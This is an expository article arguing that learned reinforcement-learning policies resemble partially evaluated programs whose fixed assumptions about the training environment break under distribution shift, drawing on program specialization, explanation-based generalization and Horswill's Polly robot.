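# Learned policies as specialized programs, and why their fixed assumptions fail under distribution shift

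## Policies, training distributions and the question

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The result is a policy, the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Learned policies play video games, move simulated robots and steer simulated cars, but they often fail when the environment differs, sometimes only slightly, from the one they trained in.

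An idea from computer programming may help explain these breakdowns. A programmer who knows that one of a program's inputs will always have the same value can work out in advance everything that depends on it, then remove the input. The shortened program runs faster and stays correct as long as the input would have kept that value. Perhaps training does something similar to a policy, with facts about the training environment as the removed input.

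### Policy, reward and training distribution

When a commuter drives to the office, the state consists of the car's position and the traffic around it. The actions are turning, braking and waiting, and the driver receives a reward for arriving. A policy assigns a probability to each action a in each state s, written π(a | s). Drivers cannot see round corners, and many artificial agents have similarly limited information, so in practice the policy often works from a partial observation of the state.

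The standard aim of training, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return adds up the rewards that the agent collects, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

The training objective is an expectation over the situations that occur in training. A situation that never occurs adds nothing to it, so the objective does not constrain what the policy does in that situation.

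The training distribution is the set of situations that training draws from and how often each occurs. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call each situation a level, as in a video game, and describe training and deployment as two probability distributions over levels. Distribution shift is a difference between these distributions. In Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, the standard protocol trains a policy on 200 levels and tests it on the full range that the generator can produce. Much other work has tested policies in exactly the environment used for training. According to Kirk and colleagues, that practice produced policies that did badly in slightly adjusted environments and often failed when only the random seed behind the starting conditions changed.

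### What can shift

Three kinds of change could disrupt the commuter's routine. Fog could hide the road signs, which changes what the commuter observes. Ice could make the brakes work differently, which changes how the world responds to an action. The firm could move to another building, which changes where the reward is.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make such distinctions exact. They write one step of interaction as a state s, an observation o, an action a, a next state s′ and a reward r, and split the joint probability into factors:

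p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

A shift occurs when the rule behind at least one factor changes, such as when obstacles that moved one cell per step start to move two. While the rule stays constant, the moving obstacles produce new scenes without any shift. The scheme has five sources of shift: the starting state, the observation, the machinery that runs the policy (rounding numbers more coarsely, for example), the world's response, and the reward rule.

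In the scheme of Wibowo and colleagues, the office move is a shift in the starting state, though it is easy to mistake for a shift in the reward rule. Only the layout of the town has changed, and arriving at the office still earns the same reward. If the reward rule had shifted, the same arrival would earn a different reward. A policy can therefore be wrong about where the reward is even when the rule for giving rewards was correct throughout.

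A policy can cope with one kind of change and fail under another, so a claim that it is "robust" is not very informative unless the kind of change is specified. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results for two methods of training robot-hand controllers from camera images, PIE-G and SGQN, which had similar success rates in training (about 86% and 89%). Under severe changes of colour and texture, the success rate fell to 60% for PIE-G and 32% for SGQN. Under severe changes of camera position, it fell to 16% for PIE-G and 51% for SGQN.

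### Underspecification

Knowing what has shifted is not enough to predict how a policy will respond, because training rarely singles out one policy. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. These models may still differ greatly on data from other distributions.

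D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the average time D for which they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, nearly everyone is still susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. For example, infections grow at 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, but also if β is 0.7 and D is 2 days. Yet the share of the population infected at one time peaks at about 30% with the first pair of values and under 5% with the second. When they fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

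Large networks behave the same way. The same researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. On the usual test, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The classifiers' scores on the usual test showed no clear correlation with their scores on the pixelated images.

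D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which a feature predicts the answer in the training data but not in use. If a model must rely on that feature to get the best score, every well-trained model will share the defect. Under underspecification, one of the top-scoring models may be good, but the training procedure cannot identify it.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) demonstrate this for policies in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They computed an optimal policy for a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel, and trained 100 networks to imitate it, each from a different seed. They compared the results exactly, instead of by sampling, using a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach. Of the 100 networks, 82 completed the five jobs with certainty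 and behaved identically while doing so. They then tested five of these 82 on more jobs. At seven jobs, one still always succeeded, one succeeded with probability 0.94, one with probability 0.18, and two never did. At nine jobs, all five failed every time, although an optimal policy could still complete them all. These networks learned by imitation and not from reward, but in both cases the training data does not determine how a policy behaves outside the training distribution.

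Training a network to copy a better network's behaviour does not seem to make it generalize as well. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language-model-style networks on statements about the geometry of cities, varying only the seed. The networks' training losses ended within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then taught every network a new task using groups of cities from the same part of the world, and tested it on groups that mixed the Americas with everywhere else. Accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Training a poor network to match a good one's outputs left its accuracy at 0.07, while training it to match the good one's internal representation raised it to about 0.28. Two systems can therefore behave almost identically but differ internally in ways that determine how they behave after further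 training.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out in *Predicting is not Understanding* that we cannot use performance in the training domain to select the model that will work well in other domains "without additional assumptions". An explanation of how learned policies fail has to include some of those assumptions.

### Planning afresh and following a routine

A commuter starting a new job looks at a map each morning, compares the routes and picks one. A year later, the commuter drives the usual route from habit. On an ordinary day, someone watching the car could not tell which method the commuter was using. But if the council closes a bridge or the firm moves across town, a commuter who still checks the map picks another route before leaving home, while one who drives from habit may well end up at the closed bridge or the old office.

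Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied this contrast for decades. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (2015), Gillan, Otto and colleagues give the example of learning to drive, where a beginner plans each manoeuvre but with practice changes gear automatically. In the review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), Dolan and Dayan describe the two methods in terms of reinforcement learning. Model-based control uses a learned model of the environment to build a tree of possible actions and their consequences, then searches it for the best branch. Model-free control stores an estimate of how well each action has turned out and acts on that estimate. As the tree deepens, searching it soon takes too much computation. Looking up a stored estimate takes little, but the estimate reflects past rewards, and only new experience can correct it.

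The standard test for telling habits from goal-directed actions is to change the value of the outcome. Experimenters train an animal or a person to act for a reward, make the reward less valuable (for example, by feeding the subject that food until they want no more), and then watch whether the action continues while they withhold the reward. In one such experiment that Dolan and Dayan review, people with little training responded to the change in value, but long practice in unchanging conditions had made others insensitive to it.

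Most behaviour mixes the two methods, and Dolan and Dayan treat them as ends of a spectrum. The comparison with artificial agents is also imperfect in two ways. First, a commuter who meets a closed bridge will learn a new route within days, whereas engineers often stop all learning before they deploy a policy. Second, a trained network may do something like planning when it runs, so a learned policy is not necessarily a routine. The comparison still holds for the tradeoff that statisticians call amortization, in which the heavy computation is done once and the answers are reused, even though they embody the conditions under which they were computed.

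### The question and the tests of an answer

Researchers use a context c to represent facts that stay fixed within one environment but may differ in another. The environment's response and the reward both depend on c. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses this notation and observes that policies trained with neural networks tend to overfit to their training context.

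Suppose c kept a single value, c₀, throughout training. One policy reads c and adjusts its actions to it, while another ignores c and always does what is right for c₀. Both collect the same reward, so reward alone cannot favour the first, however long training goes on. This follows from the definitions, but whether real training tends towards the second policy is an empirical question.

The second policy depends on a fact that it does not represent. A policy represents a fact only if something in its input or internal state varies with the fact and changes the policy's actions accordingly. The routine commuter's turns are right only if the bridge is open, but nothing in the routine represents whether it is. We can call such a fact a frozen assumption, meaning that the policy works only if the fact is true but does not check it.

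Fixed assumptions might explain both of the ways an agent can fail in new conditions that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, an agent trained to fetch a coin from the end of each level still runs skilfully to the end after the coin has moved.

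Abdel Sadek and colleagues show how the second kind can survive training. They define a proxy goal as one that rewards nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations and very different behaviour in some new ones. If the two goals conflict in a fraction α of training levels, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most α of the achievable return. If training stops once a policy scores within ε of the best possible score, the proxy-following policy meets that criterion whenever α is no larger than ε. They prove that such a policy can meet the criterion, but not whether training will find it.

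If a fact never changed in training, does the learned policy come to depend on it without representing it? If so, does that explain why some systems fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal? No published work appears to give a complete answer. The parts of one come from programming-language theory, robotics, statistics and reinforcement learning, and some of the links between them are inferences.

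A usable account has to explain the details of the failures already recorded. The taxi networks were all trained with exactly five jobs, but at seven jobs one never failed and two always did, so the fixed number of jobs does not fully explain the failures. An explanation based on frozen assumptions has to allow for that variation or identify what else caused it. It also has to explain why some skills survive a change that ruins others.

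Predicting a policy's failures is a harder test of this account than explaining them afterwards. Any training environment holds thousands of things constant, from the strength of gravity to the colour of the walls, and most of them turn out not to matter. After a failure, someone can always find one that changed and blame it. The account is useful only if it lets researchers predict, from a description of the training, which changes will break the policy and what the policy will do instead.

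The last test is whether a designer could act on it. A designer with a limited budget has to know which facts to vary during training and which to monitor once the policy is in use. Nobody needs a theory to recommend training on more varied situations, and the robot-hand results suggest that doing so guarantees little, since resistance to one kind of change did not carry over to another.

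## Partial evaluation, or specializing a program to a known input

Computer scientists have an exact theory of how to shorten a program by fixing some of its inputs in advance, a technique called partial evaluation or program specialization.

Futamura (1999), in *Partial Evaluation of Computation Process*, a revised reprint of a paper from 1971, defined the operation. The specializer evaluates whatever parts of a computation the available values allow and leaves the rest intact. In their textbook *Partial Evaluation and Automatic Program Generation*, Jones, Gomard and Sestoft (1993) present it as doing in two steps what a program normally does in one. Normally a program p takes both its inputs, s and d, and computes p(s, d). In the two-step version, another program, the specializer, takes p and s and produces a new program r, which can then run on any d:

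r = mix(p, s), where r(d) = p(s, d) for every d.

Here mix is the specializer, named after Mix, a system built in Copenhagen. *The Genesis of Mix* (Sestoft and Søndergaard, 2024) tells that system's history. The static input s has a value before the program runs, while the dynamic input d arrives with each run. The original program p is called the general program, and the new program r is called the residual program. The Copenhagen group first called static and dynamic inputs "known" and "unknown", but later dropped those words as too anthropomorphic. The older words could also mislead, because the residual program need not contain the static value anywhere.

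### A worked example

The following program raises x to the power n:

power(n, x) = 1 if n = 0; otherwise x × power(n − 1, x).

Suppose that n is always 3. The specializer first reaches the test n = 0. Since 3 is not 0, the branch that returns 1 can never run, so the specializer deletes both the branch and the test. This leaves x × power(3 − 1, x). The specializer can already do the subtraction, a step called constant folding, and gets power(2, x). It then replaces that call with the body of the function and starts again. Programmers call this unfolding, or loop unrolling when the program uses a loop and the specializer writes out each pass separately. The whole process is:

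power(3, x)
= x × power(2, x)
= x × (x × power(1, x))
= x × (x × (x × power(0, x)))
= x × (x × (x × 1))
= x × x × x

When n reaches 0, the test succeeds and the specializer deletes the other branch. Getting to the last line also requires a built-in rule that multiplying by 1 changes nothing. For each x, the general program performs four tests, three subtractions and three multiplications, while the residual program performs only two multiplications.

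Specializing takes time too, so it saves time overall only if the residual program runs often enough. Futamura's example is f(x, y) = x × (x × x + x + y + 1) + y × y, which takes three multiplications and four additions. With x fixed at 1, the specializer can compute that x × x + x + 1 is 3, leaving 1 × (3 + y) + y × y, which takes two multiplications and two additions. If an addition takes time a and a multiplication takes time m, each run saves 2a + m. If specializing takes time k, it takes k/(2a + m) runs to recover that time.

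A residual program can satisfy the specialization equation without being any faster. In *MIX*, Jones, Sestoft and Sondergaard (1989) give two residual programs for a slightly cleverer power function with n fixed at 5. One keeps the whole general program and adds a line that calls it with n = 5. The other is just x × (x²)². Both give the same answer for every x, but only the first still contains the 5, which a programmer could change to 6 to compute sixth powers. A residual program's outputs therefore do not show how much of the general program it retains.

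### Which parts can run early

Many specializers begin with a binding-time analysis, which labels each part of the general program static or dynamic. The analysis needs to know which input is static, but not its value. Sestoft and Søndergaard call a variable static if its values depend only on static input. An expression is static if it is a constant, a static variable or a combination of static parts. When n is static in the power program, so are the test n = 0 and the subtraction n − 1, while the multiplication is dynamic because it involves x. According to the lecture notes *Partial Evaluation, Part 2*, a dynamic part may depend on a static one, but a static part may never depend on a dynamic one. If a static part depended on x, the specializer would have to compute it without a value for x.

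Now suppose that x is always 2 and n varies. The test n = 0 becomes dynamic, so the specializer cannot tell how many multiplications to write out, and the repetition stays:

power₂(n) = 1 if n = 0; otherwise 2 × power₂(n − 1).

This is hardly faster than the original. The fixed value 2 appears explicitly in the residual program, whereas n = 3 appeared only as the number of x's multiplied together.

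A residual program can keep part of the known input as a constant and reflect the rest only in its structure. *Tutorial Notes on Partial Evaluation* (Consel and Danvy, 1993) gives the example of a function that prints text according to a control string. The string in the example specifies a number, the words "is not", a piece of text and a new line. The general function reads the string character by character on every call. The residual program for that string performs four printing operations in sequence and never refers to the string. It keeps the words "is not" as a constant, but the codes for the number and the text are reflected only in the choice and order of the operations.

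How the general program is written also affects the residual program. Consel and Danvy compare (x + y) + z with x + (y + z), which are always equal. If x is known to be 2 and y to be 3, the first becomes 5 + z. The second becomes 2 + (3 + z), because both of its additions involve z, so a specializer without rules for regrouping sums cannot do either in advance. Two general programs that compute the same function can therefore produce residual programs in which the same known inputs appear differently.

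An analysis that labels everything in advance has to be cautious. For example, if one branch of a conditional is static and the other dynamic, it labels the whole conditional dynamic. "Online" specializers instead decide as they go, using the actual values, so they can often simplify more but take longer to run. The Copenhagen group tried the online approach first, but their early residual programs were often trivial, endless or enormous, and one filled the department's disk. The group succeeded in late 1984, after they began labelling programs in advance.

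### Compiling as specialization

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. It takes the text of a source program and some data, and does what the source program specifies. People often run the same source program many times on different data, so its text is a natural static input:

target = mix(interpreter, source), where target(d) = interpreter(source, d) for every d.

The residual program does the same job as the source program, but it is in the language the interpreter was written in. The specializer has therefore compiled the source program, which is known as the first Futamura projection.

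Jones and colleagues demonstrated it with a small language in which subtraction never goes below zero. Their source program takes a number x and tries y = 0, 1, 2 and so on until x² − (y² + 5) is zero. The interpreter spends much of its time identifying the next piece of the source program and looking up variables by name. The specializer does this work in advance because it doesn't depend on x, leaving the residual program to search for y once x is known. By a rough count, each pass through the search took 119 steps with the interpreter and 20 with the residual program.

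This works only if the interpreter keeps static and dynamic information separate. Sestoft and Søndergaard describe a common design that stores each variable's name next to its value in one list. The names are static and the values dynamic, but their simple binding-time analysis labelled the entire list dynamic, so the specializer could evaluate almost nothing in advance. Storing the names and values in separate lists solved the problem.

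Futamura also pointed out that a specializer can produce a compiler by specializing itself to an interpreter. Mix was the first system to produce nontrivial compilers this way.

An interpreter can run any program in its language, but a compiled program does only one job. Likewise, an agent that takes its goal as an input can pursue more goals than an agent with one goal built in. This similarity suggests how training might build a goal into a policy, but programming-language theory does not show that training does this.

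### What the guarantee covers

The specialization equation holds for every dynamic input, including untested ones. For example, the program x × x × x gives the right cube for every number. *On-line and off-line partial evaluation* (Consel and Khoo, 1995) proves both approaches to specialization correct for a simple programming language.

Consel and Danvy guarantee that the general and specialized programs give the same result only when both terminate. Jones and colleagues give an example of a program that pairs x with the result of an endless computation and then returns only x. The general program runs forever, but a specializer with x fixed at 7 can discard the unused computation and produce a program that returns 7. Jones and colleagues did not consider this difference a serious problem in practice. The specializer may also run forever.

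The equation does not cover other values of the static input. If the task changes from cubes to fourth powers, the residual program still returns 8 for x = 2, though the correct answer is now 16. The program does not take the exponent as an input, so it cannot adjust, and it gives no error message. Its output is still correct when x is 0 or 1, so a quick test could miss the problem.

A change in the static input can cause different kinds of failure. In the printing example, suppose the control string changes from "is not" to "is", and the data are the number 8 and the word "even". The general program prints "8 is even", but the residual program, still specialized to the old string, prints "8 is not even", which is well formed but false. If the new string instead puts the text before the number, the residual program tries to print a word as a number and may stop with an error. The first failure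 resembles goal misgeneralization, and the second resembles a capability failure.

A residual program can also read a changed fact and still return the wrong result. Consel and Danvy describe specializers that use a property of an input instead of its exact value. For example, a program for absolute values returns x if x is at least 0 and −x otherwise. A specializer that assumes x is never negative can remove the test and leave a program that returns x. Given −4, this program reads it and returns −4. Many learned policies may be closer to this case, since an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level can still see the coin after it moves. Some compilers keep run-time checks for such assumptions, but the equation does not require them.

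### Learning a rule from one example

In the 1980s, researchers connected partial evaluation with a form of machine learning called explanation-based generalization. This method can learn a rule from one example by proving why the example is correct (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986), whereas most methods of the time looked for features that many examples shared. The learner starts with a domain theory, which is a set of general rules and facts about the subject, and an operationality criterion, which limits the learned rule to conditions that are easy to check.

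In one of their examples, the learner has to recognize when it is safe to stack one object on another. According to the domain theory, this is safe if the lower object is not fragile or the upper one is lighter. An object's weight is its volume times its density, and an end table weighs 5 by default. The training example is a red box on a blue end table. The box has volume 1 and density 0.1, so it weighs 0.1, which is less than 5, and the stack is safe. The colours play no part in the proof, so the learner ignores them. It then works back through the proof, replacing the particular box and table with variables, and arrives at this rule:

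It is safe to stack x on y if y is an end table and the volume of x times its density is less than 5.

Van Harmelen and Bundy (1988) argued in *Explanation Based Generalisation = Partial Evaluation* that the two techniques are essentially the same. In the stacking example, the domain theory is fixed, like a static input, while the facts about particular objects vary, like a dynamic one. The operationality criterion determines which conditions are left to check when the rule is used. The learner replaces "lighter" with its definition in terms of weight, then replaces each weight with the rule for finding it, as the specializer did when it unfolded power(2, x). The learner also writes the table's weight, 5, into the rule.

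The learned rule checks whether the lower object is an end table but assumes that end tables still weigh 5. Suppose someone replaces the tables with ones that weigh 3 and updates the domain theory. Reasoning from the updated theory, the learner could no longer use a table's weight to justify stacking a box that weighs 4 on it, but the learned rule would still allow the stacking.

Both methods speed up reasoning but produce no new conclusions, as Friedman and Benjamin (1990) note in *Generation of Expert Systems by Partial Evaluation*. Everything in the learned rule already followed from the domain theory. A policy trained by reward usually starts without such a theory, so the equivalence does not show that its training is partial evaluation.

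*Explanation Based Program Transformation* (Bruynooghe, De Raedt and De Schreye, 1989) says that the point of explanation-based learning is to use a training example to control partial evaluation. Without an example, a specializer would expand every way of showing that one object is lighter than another. With two ways to find each object's weight, there are four combinations. The specializer can delete the one in which both objects are end tables, since 5 is not less than 5, but three remain, and it still has to deal with fragility. The training example, the box on the table, selects one of the three.

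Friedman and Benjamin point out that letting problems guide specialization avoids preparing knowledge that nobody will use. Their system for diagnosing faults in power supplies specializes a general model of faults to a particular circuit. It fills in most of the specialized model during diagnosis, adding the possible causes of a symptom only when a user reports that symptom. This relies on the rule of thumb that knowledge needed once will probably be needed again.

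Clark and Holte (1992), in *Lazy Partial Evaluation*, warn that full partial evaluation can need vast amounts of memory. Explanation-based generalization needs less, but because it favors reusing earlier proofs, it can choose a poor one. Their hybrid method also stores information from failed proofs, and replaces the original definition with the stored results.

Traditional explanation-based systems, by contrast, add learned rules without removing old ones, as Bruynooghe and colleagues point out. They can therefore still use their domain theory for a stack with no end table. But if such a system tries the learned rule first, it still uses the outdated table weight, because the rule applies to the new table and gives an answer before the system consults the theory.

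## Specializing an agent to its environment

A specializer can fix an input only if someone supplies its value. Robot designers rarely have a complete description of the place where a robot will work, yet a robot that does well in one building may fail in the next, much as a residual program fails when its static input changes. The closest existing theory of this dependence comes from Horswill's *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*, which studies a single robot, Polly. Polly patrolled a floor of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the early 1990s and gave tours to visitors. The paper matches each way Polly saved computation with the fact about the building that made it safe.

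Polly had one camera, which produced images of 64 by 48 pixels, and it chose new motor commands 15 times a second. Horswill reports in *Polly* that the program took less than a thousand lines of code, excluding device drivers and data structures.

### From measuring depth to finding carpet

Suppose the robot has to turn towards whichever side has more free floor. A single image does not give distances, so a common solution uses two cameras. A stereo program finds distinctive features in both images, usually edges, and matches them. It works out each feature's distance from how far the feature shifts between the images, then marks which parts of the floor have something on them.

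Stereo matching takes a lot of computation. Worse, the lab's carpet looked blank from a distance, so the most important part of the image had no features to match. A stereo program can fill the gap by treating blank regions as flat surfaces, but then its answer is right because office floors happen to be flat, not because it measured them.

Polly used the blankness of the carpet. Its program marked every pixel that differed noticeably from its neighbours, then scanned each column of the image from the bottom up until it reached a marked pixel. The pixels it passed over formed a blob that covered the visible carpet, and the robot turned towards the side where the blob was taller.

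Horswill derives Polly's program from the stereo program by replacing one measurement with another three times. The robot only compares left with right, so it can use any quantity that always increases with distance instead of distances in metres. If u is a strictly increasing function, the test "distance > T" always has the same result as "u(distance) > u(T)". This replacement depends on the task but not on the building.

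Height in the image indicates which points are farther away if everything in view rests on a flat floor, a condition Horswill calls the ground-plane constraint. For a level camera at height h with focal length f, a point on the floor at distance Z appears f × h/Z below the centre of the image. If the camera is 0.6 metres up, points 1, 2 and 3 metres away appear 0.6f, 0.3f and 0.2f below the centre, so farther points are higher in the image. The camera on Horswill's robot Polly tilted downwards, which changes the formula but not the order.

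Suppose the front edge of a low table is 1 metre away and 0.4 metres off the ground. The edge appears (0.6 − 0.4) × f/1 = 0.2f below the centre, where the floor 3 metres away would appear. A robot that relied on image height would keep driving towards the table.

The program still has to tell floor from objects. In general this may be harder than measuring depth, but in the lab a texture detector could do it. The background-texture constraint that justifies this allows fine markings on the floor but no coarse ones. It also requires that every object have some coarse markings, that the light be even, and that nothing be too close to the camera. Horswill proves that, under these conditions, a filter that responds only to sufficiently coarse detail separates objects from floor.

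On a carpet with large flowers, the robot would treat each flower as an obstacle and turn away from empty floor. Image height would still be a good measure of distance, so a designer would have to replace only the texture detector, perhaps with one that recognizes the carpet's colours.

A cliff edge is more dangerous. If the surface below the drop is as blank as the floor above it, the program marks nothing there and counts the drop as free floor. Uneven light might produce a visible line at the edge and make the robot stop, but the program has no way to detect the drop itself. A stereo program that treats blank regions as flat has the same weakness, so the simplicity of Polly's program is not the cause.

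### Habitats and conditional equivalence

Horswill defines an agent's habitat as the set of environments in which the agent works. Two agents are conditionally equivalent, given a constraint C on the environment, if they behave equivalently in every environment that meets C. What counts as equivalent depends on the task, and often the only thing that matters is whether the agent works. Writing (a, e) for the behaviour of agent a in environment e, the formula is:

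a₁ ≡ a₂ given C if, for all e₁ and e₂: when C(e₁) and C(e₂) hold, (a₁, e₁) ≡ (a₂, e₂).

Taken literally, this compares one agent in one environment with the other agent in a different environment. That is too strict, because an agent that worked in only some of the environments meeting C would not be equivalent even to itself. The definition in words needs only one environment at a time:

for every e that meets C, (a₁, e) ≡ (a₂, e).

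To analyse a specialized agent s, Horswill starts from a more general agent g and changes it step by step. Each step gives an agent that is conditionally equivalent to the one before:

g ≡ s₁ given C₁, s₁ ≡ s₂ given C₂, and so on until sₙ₋₁ ≡ s given Cₙ.

This sequence is a derivation of s from g. Writing H(a) for the habitat of a, it follows that:

H(s) ⊇ H(g) ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ.

To see why, suppose g works in an environment where every constraint holds. Because g works and C₁ holds, s₁ works there too. Because s₁ works and C₂ holds, s₂ also works, and so on down to s.

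The right-hand side is a set of environments in which s is sure to work, but s may also work elsewhere. One of the constraints may be stricter than necessary, or s may succeed where g fails. So when an environment breaks a constraint, the agent is no longer guaranteed to work, but it won't necessarily fail. When the robot Polly visited Brown University, the building had a downward staircase. Horswill (1994), in *Specialization of Perceptual Processes*, thought the robot might have detected the edge and stopped, but was "not brave enough to test it".

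The result also depends on the choice of g. If g were a stereo program that did not treat blank regions as flat, it would fail on a blank carpet, so the formula would guarantee nothing there, even though that is where Polly worked best. A derivation shows only the conditions that s requires in addition to those g already requires. Horswill remarks that truly general systems are extremely rare, and that designers often miss a system's hidden assumptions because they choose test data that satisfy those assumptions.

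### From a route planner to a few rules

The same method applies to choosing actions. A conventional robot could plan a path through the space of its possible positions and orientations, store the plan and follow it. Polly followed corridors without such a planner. At each intersection, it compared its map coordinates with the goal's and turned north if the goal was to the north, east if it was to the east, and so on.

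Horswill derives these rules from the planner in three steps. First, the building was a network of corridors and every goal was an intersection, so the robot could plan over intersections alone. Second, the corridors formed a four-by-two grid of intersections, so any move that brought the robot's coordinates closer to the goal's was a good one, and the robot no longer needed a plan. Finally, a robot heading north soon points north, so its orientation could serve as its memory of what it was doing.

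The compass rules could fail in a building where the only route to the goal first leads away from it. Corridor following would still work, so a designer could bring back planning over intersections and change nothing else. If the corridors were cluttered but still formed a grid, the designer could keep the compass rules and plan a path within each corridor. In this derivation, different skills depend on different constraints, which is one reason a change in the environment can break some skills but not others.

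Polly's program could also tolerate some large errors. In a corridor, the lines where the walls meet the floor converge in the image on a vanishing point, which gives the corridor's direction. A more general program would extract these lines, find where pairs of them cross and look for a cluster of crossings. Polly's program treated each edge pixel as a tiny line, extended it to the top of the image and averaged the results. If the edges that do not belong to the corridor are evenly scattered, this average tends to underestimate how far the robot has to turn but gives the correct direction. Horswill proves that the direction is enough for a simple steering system, in which the program directly controls how fast the robot turns. If x is the robot's heading and x* the desired one, any rule of the form

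dx/dt = −u(x − x*)

brings x to x*, as long as u never decreases and is zero only when the error is zero. A replacement measurement can therefore be wrong in ways that do not affect the task.

### Where Polly failed

The analysis implied that obstacle avoidance and corridor following should work in any building with corridors, blank carpets and obstacles that rest on the floor. Horswill tested this prediction by taking Polly to other floors and to Brown, without adjusting any of the program's settings. The robot had no map of these places, so the tests left out navigation to a goal.

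The robot could follow corridors and avoid obstacles on every floor of its home building except the ninth floor and the basement, which had shiny linoleum. Reflections of the ceiling lights looked like objects on those floors. Because the reflections moved with the robot, it could back away from one that appeared too close until it hit a wall.

Boundaries between carpets also caused trouble, so Polly's program had a special check for them. If it found a horizontal edge of medium contrast near the bottom of the image, with no bright pixels around it, it ignored horizontal edges until the robot had crossed the boundary. The check worked when the robot approached a boundary head-on, but when a boundary ran parallel to the wall, the robot stayed in the strip between the boundary and the wall.

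Bright sunlight from office doorways also looked like an obstacle to the robot. During one long run, it stopped at a band of sunlight and grazed an office doorway while looking for a way round. Closing the office doors solved the problem.

Another failure in that run happened because workmen had installed dimmer lights, which left a dark patch on the right of one corridor. The program treated very dark areas as obstacles, so the robot veered left and lost sight of the right-hand wall. The program recognized the elevator lobby by the lack of a wall on the right, so the robot made the turn it normally made there. Each response would have been right in the usual lighting. Lowering the darkness threshold fixed this, but then the robot no longer stopped for dark obstacles in dark areas. Horswill worked around the problem by placing another obstacle opposite the shadow.

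At Brown, the light was so poor that the program sometimes missed the edge between wall and carpet, and the robot drove into the wall. Polly identified the kitchen by comparing the camera's view with a stored image, and succeeded in eight of ten trials going west and all ten going east. Horswill reports that westward recognition failed completely when someone moved the water bottles in the kitchen doorway.

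The background-texture constraint accounts for most of the robot's errors in avoiding obstacles and can be used to predict which kind will occur. Reflections, carpet boundaries and bands of sunlight put coarse markings on the floor, so the robot avoided things that were not there. It missed the walls at Brown because they had no visible markings.

The analysis did not predict every problem. Some corridors at Brown were too narrow for the robot to turn around without backing into a wall, and the derivation of its vision system does not include corridor width. The tests also covered only two buildings, and the person who made the prediction had written the program.

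### Assumptions outside the code

Nothing in Polly's program stated that the floor was flat, and a stereo program would not state it either, "except, perhaps, as a comment", as Horswill puts it. Horswill's published procedure for marking obstacles mostly consists of two tests on each pixel: whether it differs from its neighbours by at least 15 grey levels, and whether its own brightness is 40 or less. The code shows that the robot avoids edges and dark areas, but explaining why this keeps it from hitting chairs also requires knowledge of the building.

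A derivation supplies this missing information, and a designer can construct it after the agent already works. Horswill suggests imagining that a compiler had optimized the general system using declarations about the environment, then working out what those declarations must have been. He used the method mainly on finished programs, because designers rarely understand the sensors and the building well enough at the start.

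Learned policies could therefore be open to the same analysis, even if training never involved a general program. But a derivation constructed afterwards can easily be uninformative. Any two agents are conditionally equivalent given the constraint "environments in which these two agents behave alike", but nobody can use this constraint to predict how they will behave. Horswill avoids this problem by requiring each step to be a transformation that could apply to other systems, with a stated condition. For example, people can check a carpet for coarse markings before the robot arrives. A derivation for a neural network would also need conditions that people can check in advance, and the analyst would first have to find out what steps the network carries out.

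### Building an agent from a description

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling worked in the opposite direction, from a description of the environment to an agent. Their 1986 paper, *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, defines a machine's knowledge as a correlation between its state and the state of its environment, so the machine doesn't have to store statements of what it knows. Their *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* applies this definition to a single variable x, which carries the information that p if p is true in every world state where x has its current value.

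They also built tools to produce such machines. In one, Ruler, a programmer writes rules for how the world behaves and selects the conditions to track. According to *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990), the compiler does the logical reasoning in advance and produces a circuit that tracks those conditions, taking the same short time for each update. Another tool, Gapps, turns a top-level goal and a set of rules for breaking goals into simpler ones into a circuit that chooses actions. Kaelbling and Rosenschein say that a goal fixed in this way is "nothing more than a specification" of what the designer wants the agent's behaviour to make true, and the agent does not need to represent the goal.

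Such a circuit is reliable only if the programmer's description of the world is true. By the same definition of information, a marked pixel in Polly's lab carried the information that an obstacle was there. If someone laid a flowered carpet, a marked pixel would no longer carry that information, although nothing inside the robot had changed.

### One quantity in place of another

Partial evaluation is a special case of this theory. Under the constraint n = 3, power(n, x) and x × x × x are conditionally equivalent, as the specialization equation guarantees.

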